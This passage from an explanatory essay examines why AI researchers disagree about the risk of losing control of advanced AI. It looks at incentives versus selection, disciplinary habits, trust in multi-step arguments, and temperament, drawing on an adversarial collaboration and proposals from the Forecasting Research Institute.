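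Comparing professions can't distinguish incentives from selection, because optimists may be more willing to join AI companies. Surveying the same researchers repeatedly as they change jobs would be better. If incentives matter, people should become more confident after joining a company and less confident after leaving it, whereas if selection explains the difference, those who join should already have been more confident than those who don't. Anonymous surveys could also help, since people who only pretend to be confident might answer differently when their employer can't identify them.

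Disciplinary background may affect what people accept as evidence. Field cites Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, who contrasts an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a "philosophy" approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. The adversarial collaboration found a similar difference. Worried participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting.

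It is reasonable to doubt arguments that people will lose control of advanced AI when they depend on many steps. If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. But the conclusion could still be true even if a step is wrong, and a 33% chance of losing control of advanced AI would be alarming.

The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried participants thought of the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a forum post, suggests that many machine-learning researchers assume things will go well until they see overwhelming evidence to the contrary. Such researchers may sound confident about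 control without having a specific argument for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute proposes checking whether people also differ over whether to trust long arguments in other debates, and whether this difference is related to professional training. If people who distrust long arguments about AI also distrust them about topics such as climate change or pandemics, a general habit of mind would explain their scepticism better than any belief about AI. It would also be useful to know whether trusting or distrusting long arguments leads to more accurate forecasts.

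Temperament may matter too. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". He may have been partly joking, but personality tests could check the idea. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. With 11 people in each group, the difference could easily be a coincidence.
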